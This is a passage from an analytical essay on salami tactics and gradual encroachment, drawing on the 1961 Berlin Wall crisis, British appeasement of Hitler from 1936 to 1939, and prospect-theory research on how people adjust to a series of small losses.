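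The troops drove to Berlin along the autobahn, which also tested the access Kennedy had promised to defend. The East Germans let them through without comment. Johnson reported that morale in the city had recovered and gave most of the credit to the sight of American tanks. He had reason to praise his own trip, but Charles Bohlen, a senior diplomat who went with him, also called the effect on morale "extraordinary and excellent."

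### How far Americans would go in East Berlin

On 23 August East Germany restricted the Western allies to a single crossing point, at Friedrichstrasse, later known as Checkpoint Charlie. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, thought this was more serious than most people realised, because it openly targeted the occupying powers and had nothing to do with refugees. He asked how the allies could resist similar limits on the autobahn if they accepted this one. He suggested that the Western commandants tell their Soviet counterpart that they were coming to see him, arrive at a different crossing, and force their way through if necessary.

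Two days later the Joint Chiefs sent Norstad much more cautious instructions. They considered one open crossing point enough for practical purposes. They thought American access to West Berlin was worth fighting for, but access to East Berlin, though important, was not. They also told him what an American vehicle should do at the crossing.

| What the vehicle meets | What the Americans should do |
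|---|---|
| Unusual identity checks or long delays | Ask for a Soviet officer. If none comes, drive on if possible without knocking anyone down, and otherwise withdraw |
| Obstacles that people can move by hand | Clear them and drive on |
| Obstacles that need a bulldozer, a tank or explosives | Withdraw and ask for instructions |
| Crowds, or lines of East German troops or police | Try the steps for identity checks, then withdraw and ask for instructions |
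| Gunfire in East Berlin | Fire back in self-defence and withdraw to West Berlin |

This divides the response into small steps, so an American driver can push back against a minor obstruction without consulting Washington. But the East Germans only had to find an obstacle too heavy to move by hand to exceed what the driver could do. The instructions were top secret, though the East Germans could probably have worked them out after a few days of probing.

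Rusk wanted something similar for the routes into West Berlin. He told allied ambassadors on 26 August that the United States did not want to go from having a jeep turned back on the autobahn to all-out nuclear war in one move. He wanted a series of responses in ascending order of violence, but admitted that the plans and forces for it did not yet exist. The West German ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, expected the Soviets to stop short of a showdown and start "nibbling" at West Berlin's political status, so that the city might be a "hollow shell" by the time the allies were ready to fight. He asked for non-military countermeasures but could not suggest any new ones.

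### Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

In October the United States did make a stand over a much smaller matter than the wall, whether its civilian officials had to show identification to enter East Berlin. East German guards asked Allan Lightner, a senior diplomat at the American mission, for identification, and he refused. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, he came back with military police and drove in. Ulbricht then decreed that allied civilians must identify themselves. The British and French already let their officials show passports, but the Americans kept sending theirs through with an armed escort. On 25 October Clay, who had returned to Berlin as Kennedy's special representative, asked for American tanks near the crossing. Soviet tanks followed, and on 27 and 28 October the two sides faced each other at close range until, according to the encyclopedia article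 *Berlin Crisis of 1961*, Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the tanks.

The United States contested the passport check but not the Wall, although the Wall was the larger loss. The ten-slice calculation explains this better than the size of the loss does, because it also considers the size of the response. Washington had no way to reopen the border short of war, but it could meet a demand for identification with a few military policemen. The passport check also threatened an American right that officials exercised every time they drove through, and giving it up would have required them to do something new.

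Clay's personality probably also mattered. Few others wanted to make a stand over civilians showing identification, according to the same blog, and a different representative might have told Lightner to hold up his passport. A single case involving such a combative general can't show how much the availability of a small response contributed.

The episode also shows how a small response can grow. Within days, a diplomat's refusal had led to the deployment of tanks, and Moscow saw the American tanks as possible confirmation that Clay meant to move against the Wall. A defender that answers a small step with a measured response needs the other side to recognise that it is measured. In August the Joint Chiefs had warned against starting anything over East Berlin that would badly damage American prestige if the forces had to withdraw. In October both sides withdrew, so neither had to do so alone.

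### Whether the Wall crossed a line

An account published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes Kennedy as relieved when the border closed. It argues that he had in many respects set the terms himself, having signalled since meeting Khrushchev in Vienna in June that he could live with a closed border if the Soviets left West Berlin's access and freedom alone. The Soviets stayed within those limits. If that is right, the closure was not a salami tactic, because Kennedy had never offered to defend what Khrushchev took.

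Much of the evidence fits this view. Rusk said privately on 15 August that the closure would probably make a settlement easier. Bundy reported that the columnist Joseph Alsop and the diplomat George Kennan both thought the East had always been able to close the border and was bound to do so eventually. A CIA officer named Murphy recalled Kennedy telling him that week that "our writ does not run in East Berlin," although he wrote this down 28 years later. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, finds that American officials did not see the Wall as a threat to vital interests, and dates the decision to close the border to early July. Kennedy's speech of 25 July therefore cannot have prompted the decision, though the omission may have reassured Khrushchev that his plan was safe.

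Brandt, by contrast, wrote that the closure had almost completely destroyed what remained of the four-power status and had given the Soviets half of what they wanted for Berlin, and that the second act was only a matter of time. Kennedy maintained the legal claim, and he rejected Brandt's idea of declaring a three-power status for West Berlin because it would weaken the four-power relationship on which the West's objection to the closure rested.

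The two views are about different limits. The border closure on 13 August did not directly harm any of the three interests that Kennedy had listed in July, so the East Germans did not cross his declared threshold. The closure clearly eroded the four-power status of the whole city, a legal position that the West had not threatened to defend with anything more than a protest. That status had been eroding for years. Brandt wrote of "remnants" in his letter, and the West had been able to do little about events in East Berlin since 1948. East Berlin may have fallen outside Kennedy's line partly because of earlier encroachments, although the Western powers may never have had much say in a sector that the Soviet army had held since 1945.

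This makes the Wall weaker evidence for the effect of lumpy responses than it first appears. Officials looked for a response between a minor one and war and found very little, as the theory predicts, but so would a government that did not much want the border reopened. In his letter to Brandt, Kennedy gave both reasons, that only war could reverse the closure and that nobody had ever thought it worth a war. The documents don't show which reason alone would have been enough to prevent a stronger response.

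The mission's prediction of further slices was partly right. Within ten days East Germany had restricted West Berliners' visits to the East and limited the allies to one crossing. Both steps concerned East Berlin, and the Soviets never took West Berlin, where Western troops stayed until after Germany reunified. The battle group may have helped to deter a takeover, or the closure may have given Khrushchev and Ulbricht what they most needed. In Bonn on 14 August, the West German foreign minister and the French ambassador had suspected that the Soviets were testing how the West would react to a gradual takeover, while the American and British ambassadors thought that the flow of refugees had forced Ulbricht to act. All four agreed that the Western reaction would affect what the Communists did next.

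## Uncertainty about how far the steps will go: Germany, 1936 to 1939

The diplomats who met in Bonn the day after the Berlin border closed could not agree whether this was one desperate act or the start of a takeover. Defenders often have to respond before they can settle that question. The defender in Fearon's model has an easier problem, because it knows that the challenger will keep taking land, and improving its odds in a war, for as long as it can. In practice, a government with one modest grievance and a government that wants to conquer a continent may take the same first step, and both will promise that it is the last.

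### When to stop conceding

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models this problem with Britain in the 1930s in mind. A declining state does not know what a rising state wants. If the rising state's aims are limited, the declining state would rather satisfy them than fight. If they are unlimited, it would rather fight, and soon, because it grows weaker with time. Standing firm early gives it better odds in a war than waiting would, but a higher risk of a war that a concession would have avoided. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

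A simplified example with invented numbers shows where such a series might end. Suppose the defender loses 2 with each slice it concedes. In a war it would lose 30 if it fought at the first step, and 3 more for each step it waited, as the balance shifts against it. At first the defender thinks there is a one in three chance that the challenger's aims are unlimited. After each concession, a challenger with limited aims has an even chance of being satisfied for good, while one with unlimited aims always comes back. Either kind goes to war if the defender refuses a demand.

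| Step | Chance that aims are unlimited | Cost of fighting now | Expected cost of conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 | 20.6 | concede |
| 2 | 50% | 33 | 27.9 | concede |
| 3 | 67% | 36 | 34.5 | concede |
| 4 | 80% | 39 | 39.8 | fight |

The defender grows more suspicious with each demand because some limited challengers would have stopped by then. If it concedes at the third step, it loses 2 at once and faces a five in six chance of a fourth demand, which it would answer with a war in which it loses 39. Its expected loss is 34.5, slightly less than if it fought straight away. At the fourth step, fighting gives the smaller expected loss.

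The step at which the defender fights depends on how suspicious it is at the start, how quickly its position worsens and how much each step reveals. A defender that began by seeing even odds that the challenger's aims were unlimited would fight at the third step, and so would a defender whose cost of war rose by 8 at each step instead of 3. If the challenger did something at the second step that no limited challenger would do, the defender would know that the challenger's aims were unlimited and fight at once.

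The example also shows why hindsight is a poor way to judge these decisions. If the challenger's aims turn out to be unlimited, the defender has given up three slices and loses 39 in a war, when it could have fought earlier and lost 30. Conceding was still the right choice given what the defender knew at the time. One limited challenger in eight would still be making demands at the fourth step, so a defender that waits until then could still fight an unnecessary war.

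### What London did not know about Hitler

Adolf Hitler became German chancellor in January 1933, and British ministers never quite decided whether he wanted only to undo the Treaty of Versailles or to dominate Europe. So they sought a general settlement of the German complaints they thought legitimate, and rearmed in case they could not get one. As early as February 1934, a secret official report named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy."

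The British could learn little from Hitler's words about how far he would go. In May 1935 he told the German parliament that he wanted peace with all his neighbours and had no intention of annexing Austria. He repeatedly praised his agreement with Poland in speeches, and in January 1939 he called German-Polish friendship one of the reassuring factors in European politics, three months after his foreign minister had begun asking Poland to give up the city of Danzig. A challenger with limited aims would have said much the same things and meant them, so the British had to judge him mainly by his actions.

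### The Rhineland, March 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its east bank, and defined any violation as a hostile act. Germany accepted these terms again, this time voluntarily, in the 1925 Locarno treaty, which Britain and Italy guaranteed against a "flagrant violation." On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent about 20,000 troops into the zone. He claimed that France's new treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union had already broken Locarno, and the same day he offered his western neighbours non-aggression pacts lasting 25 years.

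Neither France nor Britain acted. France had the larger army but no force ready for a limited advance. Its commanders told ministers that they would first have to call up large numbers of reservists, even to respond to 20,000 men marching into German towns. Britain had refused for years to hold military talks about how it would respond to a violation of Locarno, so it had no plan either. Public and elite opinion in both countries strongly opposed the use of force, and many people in Britain thought the Germans were only moving into their own back garden.

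Remilitarizing the Rhineland moved no border, but it probably changed the military balance more than the next step did. While the zone had no German troops or forts, a German attack in the east would have left western Germany open to a French offensive, which is why the historian Gerhard Weinberg called the zone the most important single guarantee of peace in Europe. Once Germany could fortify it, France's promises to its allies Poland and Czechoslovakia were worth much less. France may have partly accepted this loss in advance. Its troops had left the Rhineland in 1930, five years earlier than the treaty required, and it was already building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its own border.

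### Austria, March 1938

Versailles also obliged Germany to respect Austria's independence, and in July 1936 Hitler signed an agreement recognising Austrian sovereignty. In March 1938 the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, called a referendum on independence. Germany forced him to cancel it and resign, and German troops crossed the border on 12 March. Hitler justified the invasion on the grounds that Austrians were Germans and wanted to join Germany. Cheering crowds gave this claim some support, but the vote he held afterwards took place under occupation.

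The German army improvised its invasion in about two days, but the much smaller Austrian army had orders not to resist. Britain had already told Schuschnigg that it could not guarantee him protection, and France was between governments. Both countries protested, and Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told Parliament that only force could have prevented the annexation.

Germany gained Austria's soldiers, its gold and foreign currency, and a common border with Italy. It now surrounded the western half of Czechoslovakia on three sides, including the south, where Czech defences were weaker.

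### Munich, September 1938

Hitler next demanded the Sudetenland, the borderlands of Czechoslovakia, where about three million German speakers lived. He justified this by self-determination, the principle that peoples should choose their own state, which the victors of 1918 had themselves proclaimed. The demand broke assurances his government had given the Czechs during the annexation of Austria. If France gave in, it would abandon an ally it had promised to defend.

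This was the only one of the four steps in which the defender had a substantial army. Czechoslovakia mobilised more than a million men behind strong border fortifications, and attacking Czechoslovakia would have left only a thin German force facing France. Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army's general staff, had resigned in August because he feared a general war that Germany would lose. France called up reservists but wanted British support, and the head of its air force warned that the Germans would soon destroy his planes.

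Britain came close to fighting. Chamberlain had agreed in principle to transfer the Sudetenland, but when Hitler insisted on occupying it almost at once, the British cabinet refused and mobilised the fleet. On 30 September 1938, Britain, France, Italy and Germany signed an agreement at Munich that gave Hitler the land on a slightly slower timetable. Altman classes this as coercion and not a fait accompli, but the method made little difference to a defender trying to work out what the challenger wanted.

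Czechoslovakia lost its fortifications along with the land, and the rest of the country became almost impossible to defend. In return Chamberlain had Hitler's public statement that this was his last territorial claim in Europe. He also had a joint declaration, reproduced by Fordham University, in which the two leaders promised to consult each other on any other question between their countries.

### Prague, March 1939

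German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939, after Slovakia, under German pressure, had declared independence the day before. Hitler made the Czech lands a German "protectorate", broke his promise to consult and ignored the Munich clause that left the final frontiers to an international commission. The official justification was that disorder in the country threatened Germany. The Czech army, without its fortifications, did not resist. Hitler boasted the following month that Germany had taken more than 1,500 aircraft, 469 tanks and over a million rifles. Germany could now also threaten Poland from the south.

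Britain and France had promised after Munich to guarantee what was left of Czechoslovakia. When German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939, Chamberlain told Parliament that the promise had lapsed because the state had already broken up from within. By this reasoning, Germany had not crossed a British line.

Within two days Chamberlain had changed his tone. He later explained that he had made his first statement before the government knew the facts. Robert Self quotes him as saying that, once he had time to think, he saw that it was "impossible to deal with Hitler" after Hitler had broken his own assurances. In Birmingham on 17 March, he argued that there had been "something to be said" for the earlier steps in the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland, because of racial affinity or just claims that others had resisted for too long. He put Prague in a different category and asked whether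 it was "the end of an old adventure" or the start of a new one.

This is close to the reasoning in Powell's model. A German nationalist who wanted only to unite all Germans in one state could have taken the first three steps. He would have had no reason to take the fourth, the occupation of Prague, since the Czechs were not Germans and Hitler had said publicly that he did not want them. The British learned more from that step than from the previous three combined, because it ruled out the most plausible limited aim.

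Self also notes that Chamberlain knew by then of widespread discontent with his cool first statement. He was under political pressure to say something stronger, so it is hard to tell how far he had changed his mind and how far his party had left him no choice.

In Birmingham Chamberlain still declined to make new commitments for circumstances he could not foresee. Britain then sought a joint declaration with France, the Soviet Union and Poland, but Poland would not sign alongside the Soviets. On 31 March, two weeks after the Birmingham speech, Chamberlain announced that Britain would give Poland all the support in its power if any action clearly threatened Polish independence and the Poles considered it vital to resist. In 1925 his half-brother Austen, then foreign secretary, had said that the Polish Corridor, the strip of land that gave Poland access to the sea, was not worth the bones of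 a single British grenadier.

*The British War Blue Book*, a collection of documents the government published after war broke out, includes this statement and the treaty of mutual assistance that followed on 25 August. The treaty dealt with small steps much more directly than Locarno had. The two countries promised to support each other against an attack and against attempts to undermine their independence by economic penetration "or in any other way."

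The new line did not deter Hitler. British and French inaction in 1936 had convinced him that neither country would get in his way. In August 1939 he told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were little worms. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September and Britain declared war two days later. Britain and Hitler had each learned about the other from every concession, but Hitler kept relying on what he had learned after British policy had changed.

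### Misreading Hitler or buying time

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders were not very unsure of Hitler's aims, whereas Powell attributes their concessions to that uncertainty. Ripsman and Levy define appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. It can serve three purposes: settling grievances for good, calming a lesser rival in order to face a greater one, and gaining time to rearm or find allies. They argue that British policy mainly served the last. In their view, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to fight eventually, but believed that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade.

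The disagreement is over which way the balance was moving. In the numerical example, the defender's losses from going to war grew with each step. Suppose instead that they fell by 3 because the defender was rearming faster than its rival. Then even a defender certain that the challenger wanted everything would concede the first slice, since it would lose 2 now and 27 in a later war, a total of 29, rather than 30 by fighting at once. It would concede to gain time to rearm, and would not need to learn anything about the challenger's aims.

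So how Britain stopped conceding is a partial test of whether Chamberlain had misjudged Hitler or was playing for time. British policy changed between 14 and 17 March 1939, when the army and air force were no readier than before, and Chamberlain gave Hitler's broken word as the reason. The guarantee to Poland is also hard to reconcile with a strategy of delay, because it left the date of the war largely to Berlin and Warsaw. Both points favour the view that he had misjudged Hitler and then corrected himself. But Ripsman and Levy argue that British leaders expected to be ready at about this time, so their account also roughly predicts a change of policy in 1939.

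Chamberlain's words at Munich also suggest that he hoped for more than buying time. He had long wanted to get "onto terms with the Germans", according to History News Network, and he believed that his joint declaration with Hitler, more than the four-power agreement, would bring lasting peace. In Birmingham he admitted he had hoped that Munich would let him take appeasement further. He could have protected his reputation that week by claiming that he had only been playing for time, but he did not, although any prime minister would find that hard to say in public.

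Chamberlain also said that he had sped up rearmament after Munich because he would not relax precautions until he was sure the policy was working. Someone who thought peace was likely but war was possible would behave this way. He need not have expected war, as Ripsman and Levy argue he did, or trusted Hitler completely, as his critics argue. A related interpretation is that he was building an air force strong enough to deter Germany, in which case the aircraft were meant to help keep the peace as well as prepare for war.

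The prime minister also did not decide alone. In *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, the historian G. C. Peden describes conflicting advice from the Foreign Office, the Treasury, the armed forces and the intelligence services. In his account, these disagreements help explain why historians still cannot agree on what other choices would have led to. Ripsman and Levy's case may therefore fit the officials who planned rearmament better than it fits the prime minister.

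Whether the delay helped is a separate question from whether anyone intended it. Peden points out that Britain won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with aircraft that Chamberlain's government had ordered. But Britain and France lost the Czech army and its fortifications, Germany gained Czech weapons, and in August 1939 the Soviet Union made its own pact with Hitler. A country that rearms quickly during a delay can still fall behind if its rival gains more from each step.

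Other explanations don't depend on what anyone believed about Hitler. *When states appease* (2014) treats appeasement as Chamberlain's way of reducing the danger from Germany while he and his party spent money on their domestic priorities. Evans's *Chamberlain and Appeasement* lists constraints on policy that include the public's fear of another war and of bombing, and many Conservatives' belief that the Soviet Union was the greater threat. Britain also had Italy and Japan to worry about. Daniel Treisman (2004) argues that scholars condemn appeasement too quickly, because a state with several challengers can rationally concede to one and save its strength for the others. These pressures made war look less attractive in every year of the series, and in Powell's terms they would have pushed the stopping point later even for a government that suspected the worst of Hitler.

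### Whether Hitler would have backed down in 1936

After 1939 many people concluded that Britain and France should have acted when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936. According to the Churchill Archive's *Appeasement*, the failure to stand firm earlier arguably deprived Europe of its chance to resist Germany without a war. Hitler's interpreter later recalled him saying that the 48 hours after the march were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that Germany would have had to withdraw if the French had sent in troops.

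If that is true, the choice in 1936 was much easier than in the numerical example, since refusing a demand would have required only a show of force, not a war. But Hitler told this story after his gamble had succeeded, when it made him look bold. Historians who have studied the German orders dispute his account, because the troops seem to have had instructions to fight while falling back. France and Britain also lacked an army ready to advance and a public willing to support it, which a show of force would have required.

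A German retreat might not have changed much. In July 1934 Austrian Nazis murdered Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss in an attempted coup. The Italian dictator Benito Mussolini, who regarded Austria as part of his own sphere of influence, moved several divisions to the border and threatened war if Germany invaded. Hitler disowned the coup and dropped any idea of invading. Less than four years later, with Mussolini on his side and no other power willing to repeat the threat, he took Austria.

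Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, argues that Hitler could be neither appeased nor deterred. If he is right, a French advance into the Rhineland in 1936 could at most have brought on the war, or a coup in Berlin, while Germany was weaker. That would have been a great gain, but French and British leaders had less evidence then that they needed it than they would have later.

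## How people adjust to a series of small losses

The defenders in Fearon's and Powell's models weigh what they hold against what they expect to lose, but unlike real people, they never get used to a loss. By 1936 many people in Britain seem to have stopped thinking of a demilitarized Rhineland as something the victors of 1918 had won and could lose, so they saw the German march as a move within Germany's own territory. Whether people see a change as a loss depends on the reference point they compare it with, and psychologists and economists have tried to measure how that point moves.

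### Gains, losses and the reference point

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes more as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, than by their total wealth. Losses weigh more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Each additional unit of gain or loss also matters less the further it is from the reference point, so the step from losing nothing to losing $10 feels bigger than the step from losing $100 to losing $110.

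Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these tendencies. They gave 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford three one-hour sessions of choices between a gamble and a range of sure amounts. The gambles went up to $400, but the students received a flat $25 and never won or lost the larger sums. Using the median estimates, the value v of a change x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

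v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

A gain of 1 scores 1 and a loss of 1 scores −2.25. Simpler bets gave roughly similar results. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202.

### Why ten small losses should hurt more than one large one

The value function implies that a series of small losses hurts more than a single loss of the same total, if the person feels each loss separately. Losing 10 at once scores about −17.1, while losing 1 ten times scores −22.5, almost a third worse. The curve is steepest near the reference point, so the first unit of any loss hurts most, and ten separate losses contain ten first units. The small size of each loss therefore does not by itself explain why salami tactics work. *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the effect with parking tickets. Someone who has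 come to terms with one $50 ticket finds a second one painful all over again, and would have suffered less from a single $100 ticket.

A challenger that takes one slice at a time should therefore cause more resentment than one that takes everything at once. Slicing must succeed for some other reason, and part of it is that responding also brings a loss. In the earlier ten-slice example, the defender's smallest useful response meant a loss of 5, which scores about −9.3 on the same scale. Losing all ten slices at once scores −17.1, so the defender has reason to respond. Losing one slice scores only −2.25, so the defender has no reason to respond, and it can lose all ten one by one, for a total of −22.5, without any single loss justifying a response. This part of the explanation doesn't depend on psychology, because a loss of 1 is smaller than a loss of 5 on any scale.

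But if responding would recover everything taken so far, a defender that added up its losses would respond at the sixth slice. It will keep accepting slices only if it stops counting the earlier ones, which happens when its reference point moves down to the new status quo.

The table below gives the loss, measured in slices, that the defender still feels just after a slice if the reference point closes a fixed share of the remaining gap before each new slice.

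| Share of the gap closed between slices | After 5 slices | After 10 slices | After 100 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 42 percent | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| All of it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reference point moves even slightly toward the current position after each loss, the felt loss levels off. If it moves 42 percent of the way each time, a defender that has lost a hundred slices feels about as deprived as one that has just lost two or three at once.

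The felt loss also depends on how often the challenger takes a slice. If the reference point closes 42 percent of the gap in a month, the felt loss levels off at nearly 8 slices when the challenger takes one every week, about 2.4 when it takes one every month, and about 1.5 when it takes one every two months. A patient challenger therefore has an advantage that doesn't appear in Fearon's model, where waiting only delays its gains.

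### How quickly stock buyers adjust

Arkes and colleagues asked 138 finance students at Ohio State University to imagine that they had bought a share for $30 and learned a month later that it stood at $36. The students then said what price today would make them just as happy as that news had. Someone still measuring from $30 would have said $36. The average answer was $40.24, so the students' reference point had apparently risen by $4.24. Another 141 students imagined that the share had fallen to $24 and gave the price that would make them just as sad. Their average was $21.49, which suggests that their reference point had fallen by only $2.51. The students had adjusted to about 71 percent of the gain and 42 percent of the loss.

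According to Arkes and colleagues, keeping the old reference point makes losses less painful. Accepting a loss as final hurts, and someone who refuses to accept it can combine the next loss with the last one, on the flatter part of the curve, where further losses hurt less. On Tversky and Kahneman's figures, the tenth slice has a value of about −1.5 for a defender that still measures from its original position, against −2.25 for one that has adjusted completely. By this reasoning people would never adjust to losses, but Arkes and colleagues suppose that "the tug of reality" moves them part of the way.

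The students adjusted further when the imaginary investor sold the share and later bought it back at the same price, by $5.84 after the gain and $3.07 after the loss. Selling seems to make people treat the earlier gain or loss as settled. A treaty in which a state signs away land it has already lost, as Spain did with Florida, might have a similar effect, although a questionnaire about shares is weak evidence for that.

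Arkes and colleagues then repeated the test with money at stake. A hundred students held shares bought at $20 that had since moved to $26 or $14, and a coin flip would move each share another $4 up or down. Before the flip, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell, and the researchers inferred their reference point from that price. It had risen by $5.93 after the $6 gain and fallen by $5.34 after the $6 loss, so the students had adjusted to nearly nine-tenths of the loss. The difference between the two shifts narrowed from $1.73 in the earlier test to $0.59.

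It is hard to know which estimate of the speed of adjustment to trust. To work backwards from the selling prices, the researchers used an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.88, partly because some answers had no solution at 0.88. With an exponent of 0.2, a single loss of 10 scores only −3.6, while ten separate losses of 1 score −22.5 in total. People adjusted faster to gains than to losses in every version of the test, so that finding is more reliable than any particular estimate of speed. The tests covered a month of imagined time or a few minutes of real time, whereas territorial disputes last for decades.

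### When both sides think they are defending

The reference point also affects how much risk a person will take. Arkes and colleagues describe an investor who paid $30 for a share that is now worth $20 and is equally likely to rise or fall by $5. If she still measures from $30, she keeps the share, because people take chances to escape a loss. If she has adjusted to $20, she sells it, because she would feel a $5 loss more than a $5 gain. The results of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment fit this. When the chance of a loss was at least 50%, all 25 students gambled more often than they accepted a sure loss.

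The political scientists Robert Jervis and Jack Levy have applied this reasoning to states. They expect a government that has lost land and not yet accepted the loss to be more willing than usual to gamble on getting it back, while the government that took the land soon comes to regard it as its own.

Suppose a defender has lost all ten slices and can give up the equivalent of five more to try to recover them. If the attempt works, it ends up 5 below where it started; if it fails, 15 below. A defender that compared average outcomes would try if the chance of success were above 50 percent. On Tversky and Kahneman's value function, a defender still measuring from its original position would try above 48 percent, while one that had fully adjusted to its losses would need 69 percent. People also tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and Tversky and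 Kahneman's estimates of that distortion change the two figures to roughly 40 and 79 percent. With or without that distortion, adjusting raises the required chance above 50 percent by more than failing to adjust lowers it.

Altman counts 28 immediate attempts to retake land. They look like the actions of states that had not adjusted to the loss, but a state acting on calculation alone would also hurry, because a challenger is easiest to remove before it has dug in.

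The challenger adjusts quickly to its gains, which makes it reluctant to give a slice back. If states resembled the students in the first questionnaire, the challenger would soon treat 71 percent of a new slice as its own, while the defender still felt 58 percent of it as missing. Their claims would add up to 129 percent of the slice, and each would regard a compromise as a loss. With the figures from the paid experiment, the claims add up to about 110 percent, a much smaller overlap. Either way, a defender that wants a step undone does better to act early.

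The October 1961 confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie can be read as an example of this adjustment. By then Washington may have come to see the closed border as normal and the identity check as a new loss. But American officials had hardly counted East Berlin as theirs before the border closed in August, so they may have had little loss to adjust to.

### Accepting gradual misconduct

One experiment seemed to show directly that people accept in small steps what they would refuse all at once. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people a series of pictures of a jar of pennies and asked them to approve or reject someone else's estimate of the money in it. Participants earned more by approving higher estimates but risked a $5 penalty for approving one that was off by more than 10 percent. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates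 were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds, and the group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for the other group.

A failed replication is reason enough to set this result aside, whatever happened to the original data. On Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers account for the data in papers they wrote with Francesca Gino, Max Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, that it had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper. Gino lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after accusations of misconduct,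 as GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reports. She denies the accusations.

Other researchers have studied people's own cheating, which bears more on the challenger than on the defender. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments in which David Welsh and colleagues found that people justify small offences more readily and that larger ones can follow. Big Think quotes the researchers as saying that about 60 percent of participants cheated for $2.50 a problem if they had earlier been able to cheat for less, compared with about 30 percent of those who had not. The journalist Tom Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports on four other experiments that suggest the opposite for corruption.

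In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that few would replicate. So neither the 60 percent figure nor the contrary finding is a good basis for saying how a government grows bolder.

### Failing to see a gradual change

A defender can also accept a series of small steps because it doesn't notice that they form a series. The best evidence comes from research on climate change, which most people experience as a slow drift in the weather. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The rest saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend over time equally strong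 in both graphs.

People who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 among those who saw temperatures. This difference is moderate, as individual ratings typically varied by more than 2 points either side of the average. Those who saw the freezing record also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The researchers found the same pattern in a replication with 440 people, in a version with a trend line drawn through the temperatures, and in a test with real lake data. The study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

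In a further experiment with 398 people, 73 percent of those who saw the freezing record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had built both kinds of graph from a steady trend, so neither contained one. They argue that a slow rise in temperature is hard to see amid the ordinary variation from year to year, whereas a lake that used to freeze most winters and now seldom does seems to have changed suddenly.

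A declared threshold lets a defender record a gradual advance as a series of yes-or-no events, as the lake's freezing does for temperature. A monthly list of how close foreign patrols came to a border resembles the temperature graph, and a list of the months in which they crossed it resembles the freezing record. If the finding carries over, a clear line makes a gradual advance easier to notice, whether or not a threat is attached to it. It may also lead a defender to mistake a steady trend for a sudden escalation and overreact.

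The benefit of a yes-or-no measure should fade once the answer is always yes. After a lake has gone ten years without freezing, an eleventh winter without ice is hardly surprising, and the same may be true of Chinese military flights across the median line of the Taiwan Strait now that they are routine. The participants in these experiments also saw eighty years of data at once and only had to rate it, whereas a defence ministry sees one incident at a time and has to bear the consequences of its response.

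### From students to governments

No one in these experiments was asked to decide on behalf of a country. Most of the participants in the studies of reference points were students, and the sums were small or hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which experienced oil executives showed the same attitudes to risk over significant sums, but those sums were hypothetical too.

The direction of these effects probably carries over to crises better than their size. When the same student priced the same gamble on different days, the average correlation between the prices was only 0.55. The share of risky choices when losses were likely ranged from 58 percent for one student to 100 percent for others. A crisis often depends on the judgement of one or two leaders, and a median from 25 people is a poor guide to any one person.

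Finding a state's reference point is harder. Tversky and Kahneman admit that no formal theory explains how people frame a choice, and Arkes and colleagues mention several candidates besides the status quo, including social norms, expectations and aspirations. They describe an experiment in which investors behaved as if they measured gains and losses from the highest price their share had ever reached. A government might likewise measure from its present border, from the border it had before its last war, or from its greatest historical extent. Which of these it uses determines whether its action counts as defending something, recovering something or attacking.

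Prospect theory is easy to fit to past decisions. The encyclopedia article *Prospect theory* lists case studies by the political scientist Rose McDermott of American decisions in the Suez crisis of 1956, the U-2 affair of 1960, the admission of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and the attempt to rescue the hostages in Tehran in 1980. Such studies can draw on what officials said at the time, which laboratory experiments cannot. But the scholar usually has to infer what the president counted as a loss from the same records that describe his choice.

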